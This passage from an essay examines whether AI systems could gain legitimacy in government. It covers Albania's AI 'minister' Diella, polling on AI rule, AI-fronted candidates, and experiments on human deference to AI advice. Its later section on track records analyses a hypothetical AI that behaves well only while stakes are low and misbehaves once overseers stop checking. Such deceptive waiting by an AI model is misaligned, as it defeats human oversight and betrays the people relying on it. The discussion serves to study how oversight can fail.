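On the demand for reasons, Engel accepts that nobody can see inside a judge's head either, but argues that people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with other people and very little with language models, which also differ from one another. He and two co-authors gave four models three moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. In two of them, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to make the sacrifice, while the other models were quite willing. When told which moral principles to follow, Google's Gemini adapted readily and Meta's Llama hardly changed. An official is supposed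 to apply the values in the law, so a ministry would have to find out which values its system already had and whether instructions could override them.

Abiri suggests that a public body could publish what the system is for and what it must never do, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and guarantee an impartial review. He doesn't insist on an explanation of every output. He also wants institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures and agencies, to write the rules the system follows.

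The outward forms of law can win some acceptance even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Abiri cites research in which legality alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A government might therefore gain some acceptance for an AI system by authorizing it by decree and giving it an official title.

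### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania's AI system Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's online services portal. By that September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

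In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. Dawn reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, and that Rama promised this would make them "100-percent corruption-free". But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions and that Diella would only process data quickly. Diella had no building, staff or budget of its own.

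A week after the announcement, parliament watched a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama had to give up part of his speaking time for it, because the presidential decree had placed Diella among his responsibilities. The avatar claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests. In another statement, quoted by El País, it said it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts.

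This closely resembles the appeal of Gladden's saintly robot, and it suited what Rama calls "a country of cousins". But charismatic authority depends on proof, and a year later Diella had few results to show. In September 2026 the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished.

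By then prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director general in a corruption case, and she was under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that people in charge of the agency rigged tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. There is no evidence that anyone misused Diella itself. The case still weakens the argument for an incorruptible minister, because the system depends on human administrators, who have relatives they could favour.

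The actress Anila Bisha, who supplied the avatar's face and voice, has also sued the government. She says she agreed to portray an assistant, not a minister.

### Who answers for Diella

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament took the decrees to the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the majority did not rule on the merits. It held that the decrees concerned one individual, the prime minister, and contained no general rule that the court could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers.

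The majority nonetheless addressed Diella's legal status. It found nothing in the decrees that made Diella, the world's first "AI minister", a member of the Council of Ministers, and called it an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The judges added that a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Responsibility for anything an official does through AI stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power.

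Two judges dissented. They would have decided the merits because, in their view, a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and they did not accept that Diella's title was only a question of image. In a concurring opinion, another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had addressed questions that nobody had asked (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026).

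The ruling gives the opposition an answer in principle, because an official with legal power over a tender is responsible for it whatever software she used, and the decrees make Rama responsible for setting up Diella and keeping it running. But weeks before the ruling, ABC Color reported that the government had never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. A losing bidder may need a named person to hold responsible, because an official who only approved the system's ranking could argue that she had no way to check it.

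Rama has since promised more checking. In November 2026 he announced a second system, *Gjoni*, which would work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. He said that losing bidders would be able to inspect every page by hand. Albeu reported him as adding that, contrary to what was said when he first proposed the idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". This would supply some of the openness that Abiri asks for, though a bidder who found an error would also need an impartial body to correct it. Engel warns that people with money at stake have a strong incentive to manipulate an AI system in ways its supervisors may not notice, and manual checks help with this too.

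Much of this is still a plan. Rama wants the procurement reform finished in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he said the World Bank had cleared 450 pages of specifications and building could begin.

### Seats on boards and in cabinets

Other organisations have given AI systems grand titles, usually with modest powers. The Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL had joined its board, but the firm's managing partner later called it an observer. In 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced ION as an honorary adviser that would gather citizens' opinions from the internet. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna,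 went further in 2025, announcing that its system would have a vote on the board, though the human directors could outvote it.

These are the appointing bodies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often anyone followed the advice. An adviser without a vote can have more influence than a director with one if the board always does what it recommends. On Rost's account of delegation, legislatures can safely hand monetary policy to a central bank because they can judge its performance and take the power back. If an adviser understood the business far better than the people it advised, they could no longer tell when to overrule it. An assessor should therefore not rely on the system's title, but find out how often the humans reject its advice and whether they could explain why.

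### Where the authority ends up

Of Weber's three kinds of authority, legal-rational authority is the one an AI could most easily gain, because people can confer it by a decision. A parliament could vote to create an office for a machine, but it could not vote an ancient custom or a devoted following into existence. So far, the authority has stayed with the people who made the appointments. Diella spoke in Rama's speaking time, and Rama described its powers and later announced a colleague for it. Diella and a human minister both owe their posts to the prime minister, but only the human has the standing to refuse an order, resign in protest, lead a rebellion against him or sign orders as her own.

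An AI system can gain power over decisions while a person keeps the formal authority to make them. A procurement officer might read the system's first hundred rankings carefully, find nothing wrong and then sign the next ten thousand unread. The law would still treat every decision as hers, and bidders would still obey because of her office. But the system's rankings would now determine who wins, and anyone able to alter the system could determine it too. Discipline, Weber's term for habitual and uncritical obedience, would have given the system a power that no decree in Albania gave it, and the officer might not notice until she tried to reject a ranking.

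## Measuring whether the public would accept AI in authority

Legitimacy is a belief among the people who are ruled, so surveys should be able to measure it. Since late 2024, several pollsters and research groups have asked people about AI in government. The share who would have an AI decide for them ranges from under 4 to 41 per cent, depending on the question.

To interpret a range that wide, an assessor needs to know who answered, what they heard just before the question, which other answers they could have chosen and what the question was about. Someone may think that an AI would make good decisions, or trust it to act in their interests, without wanting it in office, and people may still obey a ruler they do not want.

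### The poll in which 41 per cent said yes

The highest figure comes from the polling company Rasmussen Reports, which surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The company asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions" (*Toplines*, 2025). Forty-one per cent supported the idea, 49 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent were not sure. About a fifth supported it strongly and about a third opposed it strongly. Fewer would let an AI determine people's rights (36 per cent) or control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war (35 per cent).

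The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and the published questions list StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, Heartland's Donald Kendal called the results stunning and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. A sponsor that wants to issue a warning benefits from a high number, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

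The wording is a bigger problem. The policy question opened with the statement that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials", and the question on rights followed a similar remark about the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the policy question without its opening, so readers could not see that the question was leading. The question also doesn't specify who would build or control the system, or whether voters could ever take the power back. In an earlier 2025 poll by the same pollster and sponsor, 72 per cent of likely voters of all ages were concerned about AI (Rasmussen Reports, *Artificial Intelligence*).

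### Trust in chatbots and the 58 per cent

Another widely repeated figure is that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of seven rounds of online discussion and polling with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the same summary, 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The answers date from 2025, though newsletters in February 2026 described the study as new.

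Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the project's fourth round, 58 per cent of about 1,050 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent said the same of elected officials. This comparison appears to combine two questions, and the totals don't show how many people trust their chatbot more than their officials. If trust were a simple yes or no, the share who trust only their chatbot could range from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, to 58 per cent, if nobody trusts both. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds from 2025 and puts trust in chatbots lower, at 50 per cent.

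The participants were not typical either. The project recruits them through Prolific, an online service, and 67 per cent of those in its ninth round were under 35. It says that round was not a nationally representative poll. When the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 US adults in May 2026, daily AI users differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). A young, online sample therefore probably makes the world look more trusting of chatbots than it is.

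The ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, is more useful because it asked the same people several kinds of question. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under.

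For each person who wanted an AI to decide, about ten thought it could decide better than their representatives. Part of that gap comes from the format, since agreeing with a statement is easier than picking one favourite from a list. The 3.7 per cent figure for AI also measures people's first choice, and they may put up with a good deal that they would not choose. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them, yet almost everyone is governed by other humans and most people obey the law most of the time.

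### Helping legislators and replacing them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked separately about using AI to advise politicians and using it to replace them, a distinction that questions about AI in politics often don't make. In November 2024 they surveyed nationally representative online panels and analysed complete answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for each use over the next few years from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

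| Statement | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to the idea of replacing politicians with AI, and almost half gave that score to AI that only helped politicians. Japanese respondents were less negative, and their scores for the two ideas were much closer together.

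Rasmussen polled only people under 40, and younger people in both Britain and Japan were more willing to let AI take decisions. But the effect in Britain is small. Support falls by roughly 0.01 points with each year of age, so a Briton of 29 would score only about 0.2 points higher than one of 49. Age alone is unlikely to explain why two in five young Americans said yes to Rasmussen. Differences between the countries may explain some of it, and so may the wording. The British and Japanese respondents were asked about "AI or robots", which sounds stranger than Rasmussen's "an advanced AI system", and they didn't hear a complaint about officials first, as Rasmussen's respondents did.

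Americans also become cautious when asked about particular decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent had used a major AI tool and 27 per cent used one daily, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Roughly half (45 to 54 per cent, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved at all. More would accept it as an assistant (34 per cent in hiring and 26 per cent in parole). The survey used quotas and weighting instead of a random sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between using AI and wanting it in charge is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

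Acceptance also depends on the stakes. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), a later study of the same two countries, found that people were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so as decisions became more complex or discretionary. A citizen might accept software renewing her parking permit but object to it deciding whether her child goes into care. Better performance may not remove the objection. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3 per cent wanted to rely on the AI alone and 81 per cent wanted to rely on both the AI and a human.

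### Contempt for politicians

Kendal explains his poll results by saying that young people see their institutions as so broken that an AI could hardly do worse. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported a survey in which just 14 per cent of Americans trusted Congress to do what is right most of the time. An AI could therefore be trusted more than Congress and still be trusted by few people.

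Pickering and colleagues found no sign in 2024 that people who trust their government least are the keenest on AI government. In Japan, people with more trust in government were more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians. In the UK, trust in government made no clear difference to that question. The paper also cites German research in which people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics. These are correlations from other countries, and young Americans may be different, but they suggest that contempt for government mainly affects comparisons and doesn't necessarily make disillusioned voters want AI to govern. Contempt lowers the score that a chatbot has to beat, and a pollster who mentions it just before a question can nudge the answer.

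Opinions also seem loosely held. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent, while overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent. The technology had changed for both parties, so the swap probably reflects politics more than experience of AI. Small changes in wording also affect the results. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that only 28.9 per cent of Americans said generative AI systems can operate in the public's best interest, about 17 points below the Rutgers figure for a very similar idea.

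### Votes for AI-fronted candidates

Votes for AI-fronted candidates are slightly better evidence of public acceptance than poll answers. Saying yes to a pollster has no consequences, but a person who votes for such a candidate gives up the chance to help someone else win. In these campaigns, a human stands for office and promises to follow an AI system or to speak through one. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, saying that a chatbot would make his decisions, and won about 3 per cent of the vote. The same year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in the British constituency of Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve" and won fewer than 200 votes.

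Colombia's congressional election of 8 March 2026 provided a larger test. Gaitana, an avatar of a blue-skinned Indigenous woman, campaigned for seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026) reports that the electoral council rejected the original candidacy as unconstitutional and approved it only once a human formally registered. Votes for Gaitana therefore counted for its creator, the engineer Carlos Redondo, in the Senate race and for the sociologist Alba Luz Rincón in the lower house race. El País's *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial para ganar una curul* (2026) adds that any voter could choose the Indigenous ballot, which listed Redondo as one of 20 options for the Senate.

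Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat, and lost (Acosta, *Gaitana IA*, 2026). An even split among 20 options would have given each 5 per cent. Redondo claimed that more than 10,000 people had registered on its platform before the vote (El Dínamo, *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena*, 2026). That is over three times as many as voted for it, though some of them may not have been Colombian voters. After the defeat, he told La República (*Podemos llegar al mundo*, 2026) that Gaitana had fallen from first to fourth in voting intention. He blamed established politicians and scare stories about religion and AI's water use.

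The result is a poor measure of support for rule by AI, because Gaitana offered little to voters who wanted a machine to govern. Gaitana promised to put every bill to an online vote and follow the outcome, with the AI summarising the bills and helping people reach a consensus. Unknown candidates without an established party also usually do badly, though the AI may have put off some voters as well. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026, 44.7 per cent would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI even to write websites, advertisements and canvassing scripts, while 11 per cent would be more likely to.

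These elections show that an AI has not yet been an advantage in winning votes. They are weaker evidence about an appointed system such as Albania's Diella, which never had to stand for election.

### Obeying an unwelcome decision

People's reactions to decisions that go against them are better evidence of authority than supporters' enthusiasm. Almost anyone will accept a decision that grants them a loan, so a test of legitimacy has to measure whether people who are refused one comply, appeal or try to get round the decision.

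Some governments have unintentionally tested whether the public would accept automated decisions. Pickering and colleagues describe two cases in their 2026 paper. In 2020 the UK used an algorithm to award exam grades and quickly withdrew it after a public outcry, and in the Netherlands automated systems for detecting welfare fraud led to legal challenges and suspensions. People refused to accept these decisions, but the events alone don't show why. In the UK, some of the anger may have been about the grades rather than the algorithm, and human examiners who gave the same grades might also have faced protests.

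An experiment can separate the two. The closest example Pickering and colleagues describe is a 2023 UK study by Horvath and others. It used a *conjoint* design, in which researchers show people invented services, vary several features at random and see which ones change people's support. People were more favourable to AI-based public services that were accurate and transparent and had an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved or data sharing was opaque. This is good evidence that a right of appeal makes AI more acceptable to people in advance, but it doesn't show what they do after a decision has gone against them. Evidence on that seems scarce.

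A direct test could borrow from Engel's tax experiment, in which participants had real money at stake. Suppose each participant earns some money and then receives an order to hand part of it over. For half of them a human makes the decision, and for the other half an AI does. Within each half, some participants can appeal to an independent reviewer and the rest cannot. Anyone may refuse to pay, at the same small risk of a fine in every group, so fear of the fine cannot explain a difference between groups. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

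| Share who pay | With a right of appeal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Human decides** | 85% | 75% |
| **AI decides** | 80% | 55% |

Here obedience to the AI is 20 points lower than obedience to the human when there is no right of appeal, but only 5 points lower when there is one. The right of appeal adds 25 points for the AI and 10 for the human. This result would suggest that people object more to being unable to appeal than to an AI having authority. If the AI stayed 20 points behind even with a right of appeal, people would be objecting to the AI itself.

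It would also matter who hears the appeal. Pickering and colleagues cite Japanese research in which assuring people that humans remained involved increased their trust in AI-assisted decisions. Participants who pay because a human can overrule the AI may be deferring to the human. To test this, the researchers would need another group, in which a second AI hears the appeal and no person can change the result.

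## Judging whether competence alone can earn authority

People might accept an AI system that nobody elected if its decisions turned out well. Political scientists use the term *performance legitimacy* when people accept a ruler because it delivers results, however it came to power. This seems the easiest kind of legitimacy for a machine to earn, since it doesn't require ancestry, a devoted following or votes. But a good record mainly persuades people to believe a system, and they can believe it without thinking it has a right to give them orders.

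### Authority from results

Engel takes the idea from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who distinguished *input legitimacy* from *output legitimacy*. A government has input legitimacy when its powers come from whoever is entitled to confer them, which in a democracy means the voters. It has output legitimacy when it solves problems. When critics complained that voters had too little direct control over the European Union, its defenders appealed to output legitimacy, arguing that the Union's success in building a common market counted in its favour.

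An AI running a ministry would need the same defence, but Engel sees no one-to-one link between how well a government performs and how legitimate people think it is. The public may not notice good or bad government. Most problems also have several solutions that favour different groups. Suppose a system has to close one of two hospitals and picks the right one by every medical measure. The town that loses its hospital will probably still call the decision a failure. Competence should therefore earn more acceptance where people agree on what success looks like, as they do about clean tap water or trains that run on time.

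### When the results stop

Rulers who depend on results are vulnerable when the results stop. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that the Depression of the 1930s had tested this. Governments failed economically in many countries, but democracy survived where people already thought the system legitimate and collapsed in Germany, Austria and Spain. In *The Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington added that voters in a democracy can remove a failing government and keep the system, whereas people under an authoritarian regime that relies on performance have no such option. He thought success could hurt such a regime too, because people who get the growth or order they wanted may start asking for something else.

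President Suharto governed Indonesia for three decades on a promise of development and order. In 1998 the economy shrank by about 13 per cent, and he resigned that May after riots and student protests, and after much of his cabinet had deserted him. But a ruler can survive economic failure. Robert Mugabe stayed in office for nine years after Zimbabwe's hyperinflation of 2008 because the security forces and his party still backed him.

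An AI accepted only for its results would have neither soldiers to rely on, as Mugabe had, nor the reserve of belief in the system that Lipset described. Its position would be stronger if an elected government had appointed it, since voters could then blame the government and leave the system in place.

### Being believed and being obeyed

Philosophers distinguish *theoretical authority*, over what to believe, from *practical authority*, over what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority. The patient has a reason to believe it, but the doctor has not ordered her to do anything. Competence leads naturally to theoretical authority. David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it also brings practical authority.

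In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks when anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. Its orders should rest on reasons that already apply to those people, and the people must be likely to act on those reasons better by following the orders than by using their own judgement. The orders then replace their judgement instead of being one more consideration for them to weigh.

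To see why replacement matters, suppose a system chooses the right dose of a drug 90 per cent of the time and a nurse does so 70 per cent of the time. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she will still be right 70 per cent of the time, as if she had never consulted it. To benefit from it, she has to follow it in some cases where she thinks it is wrong. She could do better by overruling it selectively than by always following it, but only if she could tell which disagreements were its mistakes.

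On this account, authority varies from person to person, so the same system might have authority over the nurse but not over a specialist who chooses doses better than it does. Raz also excludes matters that it is better for people to decide for themselves. A program that was excellent at choosing spouses would still have no right to arrange marriages. Many people who told pollsters that AI should never set society's rules may have thought that laws, too, are something people should decide for themselves.

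Politics is a harder case for the theory. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test, which asks whether people act more in line with the reasons they have by obeying an authority, is inadequate for political authorities. For example, a citizen might do better by following a neighbouring country's wise tax code than her own parliament's, but she doesn't owe that country any tax. Raz is also asking the moral question of what would justify obedience. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually defer to machines, and whether they stop when they should.

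### Refusing good advice and following bad advice

Early experiments suggested that people would be reluctant to rely on algorithms. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes 2014 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error. Researchers named this pattern *algorithm aversion*.

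Experiments with chatbots suggest the opposite. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and secretly varied whether the assistant was right. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was about 46 per cent without the assistant, 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that participants who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90 per cent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 per cent of the time.

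People may also stop admitting that they don't know something when they can consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In a later experiment with no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Film trivia is an unusual task, and the questions were deliberately chosen so that the AI would give wrong answers. The result still shows that people will follow a system that has done nothing to earn their trust,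 at least when they have little knowledge of their own to check its answer against.

People with relevant knowledge of their own resist an AI's wrong advice more often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and decided whether to change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, perhaps partly because they were confident in their first answer.

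Cadets changed their answers about as often when the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent of cases) as when it was a human analyst (6.1 per cent). Evidence of the adviser's competence had a larger effect. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as they did for an adviser still in training.

### What one error costs

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that people expect near-perfection from algorithms and quickly lose trust in them after a mistake. Newer evidence suggests a gentler decline. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50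 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, using it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. So participants undervalued the best tool most, and four extra failures lowered their bids by 6 cents when they should have lowered them by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at this. Everyone also saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how a first failure affects bids. Failures on easy diagrams, which would seem strange to a person, did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

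A single error might reduce trust in a public authority more than in a diagram tool. Engel notes that openness can damage trust because occasional mistakes become widely known. Users of a private tool see only the errors it makes for them, while one wrongful arrest by a policing system could be widely reported.

### Whether high stakes make people careful

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 experiment in which 143 students chose between an algorithm that would succeed 70 per cent of the time and a human expert who would succeed 60 per cent of the time. The scenarios were hypothetical, and success paid €4 in any of them, so choosing the human cost €0.40 on average. When the scenario was about dating, recipes or weather forecasts, 70.8 per cent chose the algorithm. Only 50.7 per cent did so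 in the graver scenarios, which were about driving, medical scans or criminal cases.

Real money had a milder effect in the film experiments. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they asked the AI for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They also declined to answer more often, though still only 8 per cent of the time. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports a more worrying result. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up disease in virtual creatures with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Those who were told the disease was deadly and had a larger bonus to lose took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. The sample is small, however, and in the film experiments stakes improved accuracy even when participants hadn't asked for the advice.

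People may be more careful about whether to hand over a decision than about whether to overrule advice already on the screen, which would reconcile these results. If so, an AI would gain control of serious decisions more easily as an adviser than as an appointed decision-maker.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has made *n* decisions, all of them good, and an observer who started with no idea of its reliability wants the chance that the next will be good too. "No idea" can mean treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, so the answer is the integral of *pⁿ⁺¹* divided by the integral of *pⁿ*, both from 0 to 1:

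(1/(*n* + 2)) ÷ (1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Eight successes without a failure give an estimated 90 per cent chance that the next attempt will succeed, 98 give 99 per cent and 998 give 99.9 per cent. With *s* successes and one failure, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 3), which reaches 99.9 per cent only at 1,997 successes. A system that failed straight after its 998th success would need another 999 to return to 99.9 per cent, so some loss of trust after a single error is reasonable.

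Even a 99.9 per cent chance that the next decision will be good gives limited assurance about a ruler who makes decisions all day. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next thousand decisions will all be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1,001), or about 50 per cent after 998 successes.

The formula assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Johnson's diagnostic model was right 90 per cent of the time on cases like its training cases but 69 per cent of the time when the creatures' postures varied more, even though it had no motive to do worse. The formula also treats each decision as separate evidence, but copies of one system share their faults, so a thousand successes on similar cases may amount to far fewer independent tests. Finally, the record has to belong to an identifiable system, which is hard to guarantee if a system can change its name.

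### A record that the agent can choose

The calculation fails altogether for an agent that chooses when to behave well. A cashier who plans one large theft has good reason to balance the till every evening until the night the safe is full. Until then, her record looks the same as an honest cashier's, so an employer cannot use it to distinguish between them.

To take an invented example, an observer might think there is a 60 per cent chance that a system is reliable whatever the stakes, a 30 per cent chance that it is careless and fails one time in twenty, and a 10 per cent chance that it behaves well only while little is at stake. A record of 998 good decisions on minor matters would almost rule out carelessness, but it wouldn't help the observer tell the other two possibilities apart.

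| Kind of system | Before the record | After 998 good low-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable at any stakes** | 60% | 86% |
| **Careless** | 30% | Almost 0% |
| **Good only when little is at stake** | 10% | 14% |

The record rules out carelessness, because a careless system would almost certainly have failed by then. But it doesn't help distinguish a trustworthy system from one that is waiting for a bigger prize, and the chance that the system is waiting has risen. On the first important decision, the observer faces a 14 per cent risk of betrayal, whereas the simple formula gave a 0.1 per cent risk of failure.

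Better evidence would come from decisions where the system would really have gained by misbehaving, or from tests it could not tell apart from such decisions. Human officials pose the same problem, which is why banks audit trusted employees as well as new ones.

### From advice to dependence

A water company might begin by using an AI for advice, asking it which pipes to replace and comparing the answer with its engineers' own plan. The company relies on the system once the engineers stop drawing up a plan, and depends on it once the engineers who could draw one up have retired and nobody has learned the job. The company would lose almost nothing by refusing the system's advice at the start but could lose its water supply by refusing at the end, even though no one has given the system any new power in between.

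Good performance leads people to defer to AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to hand decisions to it, and knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people let more of a machine's errors through when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

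People may have rational grounds, not just laziness, for failing to check an AI's work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can rationally delegate too much, a problem that grows if the worker overestimates the AI. As a simple example, suppose that checking a recommendation takes £50 of an official's time and always reveals an error, and that an error she misses costs £50,000. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance of error is above one in a thousand. After 998 good recommendations, the track-record formula puts the chance at one in a thousand. After a few more, she would sensibly stop checking, and a system that had been waiting to misbehave could then do so without being caught.

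Her signature becomes a formality if she would have signed regardless of what the recommendation said. An organisation can test for this by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the signatories catch. The cadets' results suggest that training might help signatories catch more, although the groups differed in other ways too.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems already act as decision-makers in practice, while the rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still concern human officials. They want policy to treat such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. But their argument is conceptual, and much of the power they describe might equally belong to the companies that own the systems.

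### Who gets the credit

Performance legitimacy goes to whoever the public thinks produced the results. If hospital waiting lists fall after a health ministry adopts an AI system, the minister and the developer will both claim credit. Engel calls managing public perception a classic task of government, and a government that controls the announcements can keep the credit. A competent AI could therefore strengthen the authority of the government and the developer without gaining any itself.

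The objection is a strong reason to doubt that the public would come to believe an AI had a right to command, but a weaker reason to think that the AI would lack power. A president's chief of staff can decide who gets a meeting and what reaches the president's desk even though most voters don't know her name. A minister whose reputation rests on an AI system's results has a reason to keep it running, give it more to do and play down its errors, which would protect the system better than public admiration might.

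People could still give the machine some of the credit, particularly if it has a name and outlasts several ministers. A change of government would test this. If a new mayor switched off the system that ran the buses and residents demanded it back by name, instead of accepting any replacement that kept the buses on time, they would be crediting the system itself.

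## Testing whether trust requires an actor who can be punished

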